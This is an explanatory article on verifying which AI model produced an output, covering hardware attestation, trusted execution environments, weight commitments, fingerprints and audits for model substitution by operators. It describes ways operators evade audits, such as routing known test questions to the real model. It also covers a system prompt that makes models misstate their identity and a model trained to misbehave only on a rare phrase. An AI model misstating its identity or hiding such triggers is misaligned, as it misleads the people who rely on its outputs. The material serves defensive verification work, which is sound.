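# What Must Be Trusted When an AI Output Is Verified: Hardware, Timing, Verifiers and Identity Registries

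## The claim to be verified and the links behind it

A verified AI output is a text, an image or a decision that arrives with evidence of which model produced it, on what machine, and when. Suppose a hospital receives a draft discharge summary. The draft comes with a file of evidence for the claim that company A's model M wrote it at 14:02 on a machine that cloud provider B runs. The hospital has tested M and approved only that model for this work, so it wants to know whether the claim is true before a doctor relies on the text. The hospital is the relying party, the person or system that receives an output and decides whether to believe the claim about it. Company A is the model owner, which released the model and answers for it. B is the operator, which runs the machine on which the model computes.

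The claim is only about which model produced the discharge summary, so it can be true even if the summary gives the wrong dose. Reading the text will not verify the claim, since many models other than M can write a competent or even faultless summary.

B's word about which model it runs can't be taken on trust. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model's developer, the company that serves it and its user are generally different parties, and that the company serving it may lie about which model it runs. B has a motive to lie, because a smaller model costs less to run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), says it is not uncommon for an organisation to claim to run one program when it is running another, or when outsiders suspect that it is.

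A signed log from B would not help much, because it comes from the same software that may be reporting falsely. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, says of any self-report that "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov compares such a log to the logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and asks for something closer to a flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The hospital's file of evidence is an attempt to provide that kind of record.

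The claim fits in one sentence, but the hospital can be wrong about it in seven ways:

1. Which model? Something has to pick out M and exclude a compressed copy or last year's version.
2. Which output? The evidence has to belong to this summary. M writes many other texts.
3. Which hardware? A genuine chip, with the protections that its maker advertises, must have signed the evidence. A program can imitate a chip.
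4. Which machine? Genuine chips are on general sale, and one of them may sit in B's data centre or in a stranger's garage.
5. At what time? A report on the machine as it was last month is no use for a text written at 14:02 today.
6. Checked by whom? Somebody compared the evidence with what it ought to contain and told the hospital the result.
7. Owned by whom? Some list connects M to company A, and some authority keeps that list.

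### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the file is a discharge summary or many gigabytes of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change to the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Company A can therefore publish a hash of M's weights, called a model commitment, to identify the exact model while keeping the weights secret. The hash doesn't show who made the file, because anyone who has the file can compute it.

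A digital signature adds the missing information about authorship. The signer holds a secret private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. A signing algorithm combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce the signature. A checking algorithm takes the message, the signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects the signature. Without the private key, nobody should be able to make a signature that passes. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists two assurances that follow: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed. This matters to a hospital that may later have to explain its actions in court.

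All of this depends on knowing whose key it is, and a key is only a long number. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. To check the signature, the hospital needs the issuer's public key, which may require another certificate from another issuer. The chain ends at a root, a key that the hospital already holds and accepts without a further certificate. Web browsers come with a list of roots, which most users have never looked at. Before accepting a chain, the hospital has to check every signature in it and whether any issuer has revoked a certificate.

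### The trusted execution environment and its report

None of this stops B from loading a different model and signing whatever it likes, since B controls the machine. Chip makers designed the trusted execution environment, or TEE, to take some of that control away. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry's usual definition, which requires "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot read data while the TEE is using it, alter that data, or alter the code. The first property protects the patient's record and can protect company A's weights. The hospital's claim about origin relies on the other two.

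The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how the isolation works. Data is stored encrypted in the machine's main memory. The processor decrypts it on the way in, works on it inside the TEE, and encrypts it again before writing it back. B's administrators can copy the memory, but the copy is encrypted.

From the outside, though, a machine with a working TEE looks like any other. So the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads into the TEE. On request, the hardware produces an attestation report containing the measurement, details such as the processor model and firmware version, and a free field that the software inside the TEE can fill with any data. The chip signs the report with its attestation key, a private key that should never leave the hardware. The chip maker has issued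 a certificate, called the endorsement, that this key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of signatures therefore runs from the report to the chip maker's root. If the software puts the hash of the discharge summary in the free field, the chain covers the summary as well.

The Consortium sets out a typical exchange in six steps. In the hospital's case, the checker first opens a secure channel to B's machine and then sends it a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The machine passes the challenge to its trusted hardware. The hardware collects the measurements and signs them together with the challenge, and B's machine returns the signed report. In the final step, the appraisal, the checker verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the one that the approved software should produce, and looks for its own random number in the report. If the number is there, the hardware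 signed the report after the challenge was sent, so the report is not a replay of an old one.

Sokolov tried these comparisons on a small scale with a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores measurements and signs them. One of its registers held a value that stood for the model. The signed report covered this register, a fresh random number and the hash of the outcome in an AI agent's record. An honest, fresh report passed. When Sokolov changed the register's value, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the expected state. An old report failed when checked against a new random number, and a forged outcome failed when checked against a genuine report.

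Sokolov acknowledges that the module in this trial was an emulator, an ordinary program running on a workstation, and that the model's value was a stand-in for a hash of real weights. The trial therefore gives no evidence about the strength of real chips, but it does show, perhaps unintentionally, why the endorsement matters. The checking program did not look for a chip maker's certificate, so it accepted the emulator's signatures, and every comparison came out right even though there was no hardware module.

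### Who does what

The most widely used names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published RFC 9334, but the document is not itself a standard. It defines roles and the messages that pass between them, and leaves the protocols to others.

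| Term in RFC 9334 | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device whose state is in question | B's machine, with its TEE |
| Evidence | The attester's claims about its own state | The attestation report |
| Endorsement | A statement, usually from a manufacturer, that vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker's certificate for the attestation key |
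| Reference value | A known-good value to compare with the evidence | The measurement that the approved software for running M should produce |
| Verifier | Whoever appraises the evidence, using endorsements, reference values and a policy | A checking service |
| Attestation result | The verifier's finding | A signed notice that the report is genuine and matches |
| Relying party | Whoever acts on the finding | The hospital |

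The result can reach the hospital by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, B's machine gets the attestation result from the verifier beforehand and shows it to the hospital. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the evidence and passes it unread to the verifier, which sends back the result. In both models, the verifier applies its own policy to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the hospital applies its own to decide what to do with the result. For example, the hospital might accept the result for discharge summaries but refuse it for prescriptions.

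One organisation may hold several of these roles. The hospital can act as its own verifier if it has the staff. B could also run the verifier, but the check would then again rely, indirectly, on the word of the party under suspicion.

A separate verifier saves the hospital a good deal of work, because attestation reports differ between chip makers and a verifier can issue results in a common form. Birkholz and colleagues add that the relying party then needs a trust relationship with one entity instead of a larger set. That simplifies the hospital's paperwork more than it reduces its exposure, because the verifier has itself decided to trust a chip maker and a supplier of reference values. If either fails, the hospital receives a false result.

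An endorsement gives little help with two of the seven questions. It identifies a chip's maker but not who has the chip now. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. The company needs a record of which devices it owns, because other people also have healthy laptops from the same manufacturer. The hospital likewise needs a record of which machines are B's. It also needs a record that M is company A's model, which no role in RFC 9334 covers. These records come from an identity registry, which is a list, kept by some authority, of the organisation responsible for each key, machine or model commitment.

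### Where the checking stops

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice that one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that may or may not justify the choice. A trust assumption is a statement that must be true for the hospital's conclusion to follow, but that none of the checks in the chain can test.

According to ANSSI, the attestation mechanism is secure as long as the algorithms are sound, the implementation is correct and the secret keys do not leak. The manufacturer must also be uncompromised and must not collude with the cloud provider. ANSSI notes that secret keys have leaked before. Someone who has copied an attestation key can sign a report with the right measurement, the hash of any text and a fresh challenge. The signature is valid, the certificates lead to the proper root, and the hospital's file looks exactly as it would if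 M had written the summary.

Adding evidence to close the gap also adds things that must be trusted. The hospital could require the verifier to run in a TEE and attest to its own state first, an option that RFC 9334 describes, but this produces another report, signed by another chip and backed by another endorsement. The same problem arises in the factory. If the manufacturer generates attestation keys outside the chip, it has to protect them on their way in, usually with other keys that somebody must have installed securely earlier. Birkholz and colleagues describe these as "recursive problems". In practice, physical protection ends the recursion, and in some plants that means locked doors and a short list of people who may enter.

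So the chain moves trust from some parties to others. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, security in the lowest layers of hardware removes the need to trust the vendors of operating systems and drivers, the service provider and its administrators. According to Sokolov, one must instead trust the hardware vendor, whose endorsements must be true, and the verifier, which must be independent.

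There is a decent argument that the exchange is good for the hospital. B saves money each time it swaps M for a cheaper model, whereas the chip maker gains nothing from the swap, does not know that the summary exists, and would lose a great deal if its endorsements proved worthless. But one chip maker vouches for a very large number of machines, so a failure there reaches every hospital at once, while a dishonest operator deceives only its own customers.

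The answer also depends on who might attack. ANSSI distinguishes another customer on the same machine, a rogue administrator, a person with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Hardware vendors do not undertake to resist physical attacks, which is a problem when the suspected party owns the building that houses the server. The whole approach also assumes an honest manufacturer. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found none adequate against an operator with the capabilities of a state. The ratings are largely one author's judgement (a second rater repeated seven of them) and are based on documents rather than attacks, but they are consistent with ANSSI's list of exclusions.

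Every link depends on the mathematics of cryptography being sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, working independently while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials also saw no immediate threat.

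The statement does not name the algorithms, so the hospital cannot tell from it whether the signatures in its own file are among the weakened ones. Replacements are available, since the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which have included two digital signature schemes since August 2024. However, the Consortium warned in 2022 that while an ageing algorithm can be replaced in a TEE's software and firmware, replacing it in the hardware is generally impractical. Some of the chips in B's data centre may therefore keep their original signature scheme until B discards them.

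### Adding up the risk

A little probability shows how the links combine. Suppose that a false acceptance, in which the hospital believes the claim although it is false, can happen only if at least one link fails. Write *pᵢ* for the probability that link *i* fails, in a chain of *n* links. Then

P(false acceptance) ≤ P(at least one link fails) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*

The sum double-counts occasions when two links fail together, so it can overstate the risk but never understates it. This is true whether or not the failures are related. The numbers that follow are invented. If six links each fail with probability 1%, the hospital accepts a false claim at most 6% of the time. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, if the failures were independent, and 1% if they always happened together.

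Adding the seventh link, a badly kept registry that is wrong 10% of the time, raises the bound to 16%. Making the other six links ten times as reliable lowers it only to 10.6%, so better chips will help the hospital little until someone fixes the registry.

The bound covers all the outputs that arrive, including those the hospital turns away. With six links at 1%, if the hospital accepts only half of what it receives, up to 12% of the accepted summaries could carry a false claim. The list of links must also be complete. Allen and colleagues count a program's inputs among the things one may not trust, and the hospital's claim does not mention inputs. If the hospital also wants to know that M worked from the right patient's record, it needs an eighth link and an eighth term in the sum. Real failure probabilities are also hard to obtain. An attacker looks for the weakest link, and a key that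 was safe yesterday may be on sale today, which raises its term from a tiny value to nearly 1 for everybody who relies on it. The sum is better for comparing links than for calculating a figure to put in a contract.

Suppose the hospital instead runs two checks in parallel, requiring both an attestation report and a zero-knowledge proof of inference. The proof shows cryptographically that a committed model produced the output, without revealing the weights. A swapped model gets through only if both checks fail. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.01% of the time.

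Two checks that each fail 1% of the time will both fail 0.01% of the time only if their failures are independent. Suppose that half of each check's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a hash function that both use to identify the model. Both checks then fail together slightly more than 0.5% of the time, about fifty times as often as if they were independent. If all the causes are shared, they fail together 1% of the time, and the second check adds nothing.

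Attestation and proof make a fairly good pair. Sokolov observes that they fail differently, because attestation concerns the platform and a proof concerns the computation. But if the registry lists the wrong commitment for M, both checks would succeed on the wrong model. Two attestation reports from chips of the same make are a much weaker pair, because a thief with the maker's root key could forge the endorsements for both.

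## What identifies a model

The hospital approved M, so its evidence has to distinguish M from every other model B could be running. Two mathematical methods can help. A model commitment fixes the exact weights. A fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's outputs or internal states that lets someone recognise the model, roughly as one recognises a voice. The two methods often give different results when used to check whether B has changed anything.

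### Commitments

A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so hashing them all again for each discharge summary is impractical. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models inside TEEs, describes a way to check only the blocks the machine reads. Software splits the weights file into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until one hash is left. This hash, called the root, serves as the commitment. Whenever the machine reads a block, it recomputes the hashes between that block and the root, so it detects an altered block as soon as the model needs it. Android phones have checked their system files this way since 2013. Tinfoil reasons that weights resemble system files because they are large and nobody writes to them while the model is answering.

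A commitment can be too strict. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Take a small network with one hidden layer of *h* units:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + vₕσ(wₕ·x)

Here wⱼ stands for the weights going into unit *j*, vⱼ for the weight coming out of it, and σ for a fixed function. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, B can shuffle the units and the network will give the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences. Each of the *h*! possible orders makes a different file with a different hash. For 4,096 units, *h*! has more than 13,000 digits.

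If two hashes match, the hospital knows that the weights are identical bit for bit. A mismatch shows only that the files differ. B may have replaced M with a model a tenth of its size, or just saved the same weights in a different order.

### Fingerprints

Some fingerprints come from the weights themselves. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) compares the weight matrices of two models after matching up their corresponding parts, which undoes any shuffling that would change a hash. In tests, the method perfectly separated 60 pairs of related models from 90 pairs of unrelated ones, in under 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Developers had fine-tuned some of the related models and cut parts out of others, and *AWM* mentions one case of continued training on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens (words or pieces of words). None of these modified models would have the same hash as the original.

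That test of ancestry suits a company that suspects a rival of copying its model. The hospital, however, wants to exclude last year's version of M, even though it is a close relative of M. The comparison also needs both sets of weights, which company A keeps secret.

A model owner can instead plant fingerprints by training the model to give unusual replies to secret questions. Anyone who knows the questions can recognise the model from its answers alone. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that an owner needs a great many fingerprints, because some will leak and groups of users may work together to avoid detection. Other fingerprints exist without being planted. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, a language model's outputs, treated as points in a high-dimensional space, lie on the surface of an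 ellipse specific to that model.

### Lower precision, or a new prompt

Suppose B stores each of M's weights in 8 bits, where company A used 16. This is called quantisation. If the available values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.4371 becomes 0.44, and no weight changes by more than 0.005. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 70, which saves B money on hardware. Almost every byte of the file changes, and the new hash does not resemble the old one.

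The answers change much less. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several open models with their 8-bit copies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in 8 bits. They also trained classifiers to tell the originals' text from the copies', but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

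Small models may lose more accuracy. Llama-3-8B scored 20.43% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while its 8-bit copy scored 15.24%. But the 8-bit copy's score did not vary across four runs, which is odd for text sampled at random, so the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

Now suppose B leaves the weights alone and adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. B might use it to tell M to keep summaries under 100 words and omit family history. The hash of the weights file stays the same, but the hospital gets a different summary. Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. Asking the models who they were then identified them much less reliably.

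| What B does | Hash of the weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles hidden units | Changes completely | Same, apart from rounding |
| Stores weights in 8 bits | Changes completely | Usually change little |
| Adds a system prompt | Stays the same | Can change a great deal |
| Substitutes another model | Changes completely | Change by anything from a little to a lot |

### What a full identity would cover

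Since the weights alone don't settle what the hospital receives, a full identity for M would need at least six parts:

- The weights, at a stated precision.
- The architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) counts the layout and width of the layers under this heading, along with the normalisation scheme and the way the model encodes word order.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and numbers them. With the wrong tokenizer, good weights produce nonsense.
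- Any adapters. These are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. They often sit in a separate file, so a hash of the main file misses them.
- The system prompt.
- The sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these settings govern how the software picks one. The best known is temperature: a high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

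Company A could hash each part separately and then hash the six results together:

identity = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄ ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆)

where ‖ means joining end to end. Any change to any part gives a new identity, and comparing the six hashes reveals which part B changed.

Existing schemes differ in what they include. A draft standard from the Ethereum blockchain network gives each model an identifier that covers its weights, its architecture and the machinery for checking proofs about it. The standard commits to each input separately. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, a research group, designed its CommitLLM protocol around three separate concerns: whether the operator used the wrong weights, altered the sampling or edited the response afterwards.

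Even a model's complete identity doesn't determine the text it produces, because sampling is random. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services running two open models, with each service set to always pick the most likely token, and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. Different hardware and software round numbers differently, and once a single token differs, the text after it can differ too. The hospital therefore can't verify a summary by having someone rerun M and checking for the same words.

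### Do operators really swap models?

Research on this question starts from the formal statement that Cai and colleagues gave in 2025. An honest operator's answers follow the same probability distribution as M's own answers, for every prompt. The auditor looks for evidence that they don't. The difficulty is that the operator can fight back. It can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real M. It can withhold the token probabilities that would make an audit easier. It can also swap models on only a fraction ρ of requests, so that the auditor sees a mixture:

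P(answer) = (1 − ρ) · P(answer from M) + ρ · P(answer from the substitute)

Cai and colleagues tried this last trick against a standard statistical test of whether two sets of text come from the same source. When an 8-bit copy answered 20% of requests, the test flagged a swap about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest operator. Because they built the mixtures themselves, the result shows that a swap would be hard to detect, but not how often operators try it.

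In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, often for customers in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found seventeen such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested three of the resellers on eight models each, using a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and measures how close the answers are to those of known models.

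Of the 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers one model), 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial on endpoints whose models were known, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model, so error alone would explain less than one of the 11 mismatches. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Cost-cutting does not explain every mismatch, though, since one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like the larger GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it.

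In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprinting tool still identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers. Either the tool missed a substitution three times, or the resellers ran the right model in a way that made it less accurate, perhaps with a different prompt or setting. They couldn't establish the cause. If the resellers did run the right model, a correct hash of the weights would have reassured the hospital about a service that got most of the questions wrong.

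Ordinary commercial intermediaries also vary in how closely their answers match the official model's. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. Their classifiers, trained on answers from the official services, recognised 97% of official GPT-5 answers. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the classifiers recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers as GPT-5's. The lowest figures are hard to explain unless the gateway substituted another model. Middling figures are more ambiguous, since a gateway that adds its own prompt might also make GPT-5's answers harder to recognise.

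### An audit that allows for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses that ambiguity. Honest operators choose their own temperatures and system prompts, and some apply repetition penalties, so M's outputs can legitimately vary in many ways. An audit that compares an operator's outputs with only one of these configurations will wrongly flag honest operators, but an audit loose enough to accept them all may fail to catch any dishonest ones.

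Their solution uses the fact that an operator's settings affect all of its answers, while a part-time substitute affects only some. The auditor sends, say, 200 everyday prompts and collects the text. It then runs its own copy of M over each answer and measures how surprising every token is, as −log of the probability that M gave it. A score for the whole answer compares the total surprise with what M's own text would normally produce:

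z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token *t*, Hₜ is its expected value, and σₜ² is its variance, all calculated at temperature T. An answer with a score near 0 is typical of M, and one with a score of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

The auditor doesn't know the operator's temperature, so it picks the T that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the operator's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues generated text from the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they found the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. It was between 5 and 8 answers in 200. If B swaps models on 10% of requests, about 20 of the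 200 answers come from the substitute, and with a threshold of 5, six answers scoring above 3 are enough to detect the swap.

Mei and colleagues tested the audit on 26 honest endpoints run by independent providers, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They then built mixtures with 10% substitution, using different substitutes and both short and long answers. In 13 of the 16 cases, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, and the median was 99%. Two older tests, calibrated against the same range of honest settings, detected no substitutions on short answers. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

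One of the three weak cases is close to the hospital's worry about last year's version. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the audit of long answers caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of all requests. When another provider served the same release, the audit caught it 69% of the time with only 10% of requests substituted. How an operator serves a substitute can evidently affect detection as much as which model it is.

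The false-alarm figures are somewhat circular, because Mei and colleagues classed endpoints as honest from the providers' documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the weights. The audit also requires a copy of M, so Company A could run it or let a trusted auditor do so, but the hospital could not. It tests B's service over 200 answers and does not verify the particular summary that arrived at 14:02.

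The audit also reproduces the contrast between precision and prompt on real services. One provider openly adds its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. Eight endpoints were advertised as using 4-bit weights, and the audit flagged each of them at most 1.3% of the time on short answers. The contrast is weaker on long answers, where the audit flagged some of the 4-bit Gemma endpoints in more than a third of trials. A check of hashes against the full-precision weights would have failed all eight 4-bit endpoints. The prompt doesn't affect the hash, so the check would have failed the provider with the extra prompt only because it serves 8-bit weights.

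### Is a commitment an identity?

In a series of papers in 2026, Anthony Coslett argued that a weight commitment doesn't identify a model. B can commit to any weights, run them faithfully and prove that it did, but the proof establishes only that *some* weights matching the commitment produced the output. A hash also describes only a file, and the program that produced the hospital's summary may have loaded a different one. Coslett's *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* makes a similar point about software agents, whose credentials can stay valid even when somebody changes the underlying model.

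As an alternative, *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (Coslett, 2026) proposes identifying a model by a fingerprint taken from inside it as it runs. The paper compares three possible sources for a fingerprint. Patterns in a model's replies are easy to observe, but they fade with further training, and another model can acquire them by learning from those replies. Statistics of the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens were much the same across 22 models, so they can't be used to tell models apart. The geometry of the hidden states, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer, was specific to each model and survived training that didn't damage the model. Coslett calls this geometry the structural fingerprint and reports no false acceptances in tests on 23 models.

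Twenty-three models make 253 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent trials, finding no false acceptances would be compatible with a false-acceptance rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that, since each model appears in 22 pairs and the pairs therefore aren't independent.

*Beneath the Character* (2026), which Coslett released on 8 March, makes the larger claim that the structural fingerprint is "provably impossible to forge", and cites 352 theorems checked by computer. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity*, released a week later, is more guarded, and reports that direct attempts to shift the fingerprint within a model family had no effect "in the observed regime". A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but only experiments can show that real networks and real attackers satisfy them. Coslett's company, Fall Risk AI,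 has patents pending on the method and would gain if registries adopted it, so independent tests would be more useful than further theorems.

Glukhov takes a nearly opposite view, that a model's identity is a convention people adopt for a purpose and can't be discovered by measurement. Testing can show that two models are different but never that they are the same, because models that agree on every question asked so far may differ on the next one. For example, someone could train M to misbehave on one rare phrase and leave it otherwise unchanged, and it would still pass any test that doesn't contain the phrase. Comparing the models' structure doesn't solve the problem, because the same function can be written down in countless ways. Anyone who wants to identify a model by its weights must first choose which differences to ignore.

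The argument from structure is a weaker objection to Coslett than it looks. It shows that there is no single correct way to write the weights, but a quantity that stays the same under shuffling can still distinguish one model from another, and Zeng et al. found such a quantity. Glukhov's argument about where to draw the line is stronger, because any fingerprint needs a threshold for how much difference is too much. If the structural fingerprint survives gentle fine-tuning, a fine-tuned copy of M passes as M. That suits a company tracing copies of its model but not a hospital that approved one version, and no measurement can determine which use should set the threshold. Coslett partly concedes this by requiring every identity claim to state which layer of the model it concerns.

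The two views require different registry entries. On Coslett's view, company A's entry for M should include a reference fingerprint taken from a genuine running copy, and B's machine would have to produce a matching fingerprint during operation. Measuring the fingerprint requires access to the hidden states, which only B has, so Coslett's design uses a TEE to attest to the measurement. The hospital would then depend on B's hardware for the fingerprint as well as for the hash.

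Glukhov thinks the entry should state what counts as the same model. The criterion could be identical weights, scores within a given margin on named tests, or a particular training procedure. The entry should also specify which changes count as an update and which count as a replacement. Glukhov notes that the EU's AI Act already requires "identification and traceability of the AI system", and wants regulators to specify the basis for that identification.

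The hospital can have most of what both want. Company A's entry could list the exact hash of every version of M that it has tested, including any 8-bit copy, together with the permitted tokenizer, adapters, system prompts and sampling settings. A hash is a crude way to define sameness, but it is unambiguous, and it catches the copy with the rare bad phrase. Company A must, however, test and list a new version whenever B wants to compress the weights further. A fingerprint is then most useful as a check that the running model resembles the one in the file.

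## Tying an output to a model with attested hardware

Company A can list the hash of every version of M that it approves, but the list can't show which version, if any, wrote the summary that arrived at 14:02. To show that, the approved software has to run inside a TEE on B's machine, hash the weights it loads, and sign each answer with a key that B can't copy. The signed record, called a receipt, binds a model commitment, an input, an output and a time.

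### From start-up to receipt

The hardware begins measuring when B's machine starts. It hashes each piece of software before running it and updates a register by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

The register's final value, the measurement *m*, depends on every component and on their order. If B loads a different program, *m* changes, and nothing that runs later can restore the approved value.

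Once the approved software is running, it generates a key pair inside the TEE, with a private key *k* that stays there and a public key *K*. It requests an attestation report, *R*, from the hardware and puts H(*K*) in the report's free field. The chip uses its attestation key to sign *m* and H(*K*) together. Anyone who accepts *R* can conclude that a genuine chip was running software with measurement *m*, and that this software chose *K*.

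The software then reads the model's weights, *W*, and hashes them. The hospital sends its request, *x*, which contains the patient's record, along with a nonce, *n*, a random number that it has never used before. The model writes the summary, *y*. The software reads the time, *t*, and produces

contents = H(*W*) ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*) ‖ *n* ‖ *t* ‖ H(*R*)

receipt = (contents, Sign(*k*, contents))

The hardware could sign every answer itself, which would make *k* unnecessary, but this would be slower. *KNOX* (2026), a design for testing generative models against regulations, avoids the delay by generating a signing key inside the TEE at start-up and having the hardware attest to it once. After that, each signature is a single operation in memory.

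The hardware's start-up measurement covers the software but not the weights, because the software loads those hundreds of gigabytes afterwards. Sokolov notes that some deployments don't measure the model at all. Those that do can build the expected hashes of the model's files into the measured software image, as the inference service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) does, so changing the model changes the measurement. Alternatively, one image can serve many models and put the current model's hash in each receipt. The hospital must then compare that hash with the one it expects.

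*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to link a model's outputs to a previously audited version. The approach also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. The prototype ran on Amazon's hardware without a GPU and needed a quantised model, so its evidence applied to the quantised copy, not the original.

### What the hospital has to check

A valid signature on a receipt proves little by itself. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a cryptographic alternative to trusted hardware, objects that a signed receipt comes from the same party the customer suspects of cheating. The objection is correct if B holds *k*. The attestation report is the hospital's only evidence that B doesn't hold *k*, so the hospital, or a verifier acting for it, must check the report, the receipt and the link between them.

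| Check | What could get through without it |
|---|---|
| The attestation key's certificates lead to the chip maker's root, and none has been revoked | A report from an emulator, or from a key known to have leaked |
| The signature on the report is valid | A report that B has edited |
| The TEE is in production mode, with acceptable firmware | A machine whose debugging tools let B read or change its memory |
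| The measurement equals a reference value | Software that writes a false hash into its receipts |
| The report contains H(*K*) | A receipt signed on somebody's laptop |
| The receipt's signature is valid under *K* | A receipt that B has edited |
| H(*R*) in the receipt matches the report | A receipt paired with the wrong report |
| H(*W*) equals company A's commitment for M | Another model, honestly declared |
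| H(*x*) matches the request that the hospital sent | M's summary of another patient's record |
| H(*y*) matches the text that arrived | A summary that B changed after M wrote it |
| *n* is the hospital's own nonce, used once | An old receipt |
| *t* is within the permitted window | A receipt with an implausible time |
| The GPU's report is valid and belongs to the same machine | A computation on an unprotected GPU |
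| A registry lists the machine as B's | A genuine TEE that a stranger runs |

Phala runs models in TEEs, and its customer guide, *Verify Attestation*, covers several of these checks. The guide also states that "a valid hardware quote alone does not verify a particular response", where a quote is a signed attestation report.

The hospital must also make sure that its connection ends at the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and with each, a client could check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages was among those affected.

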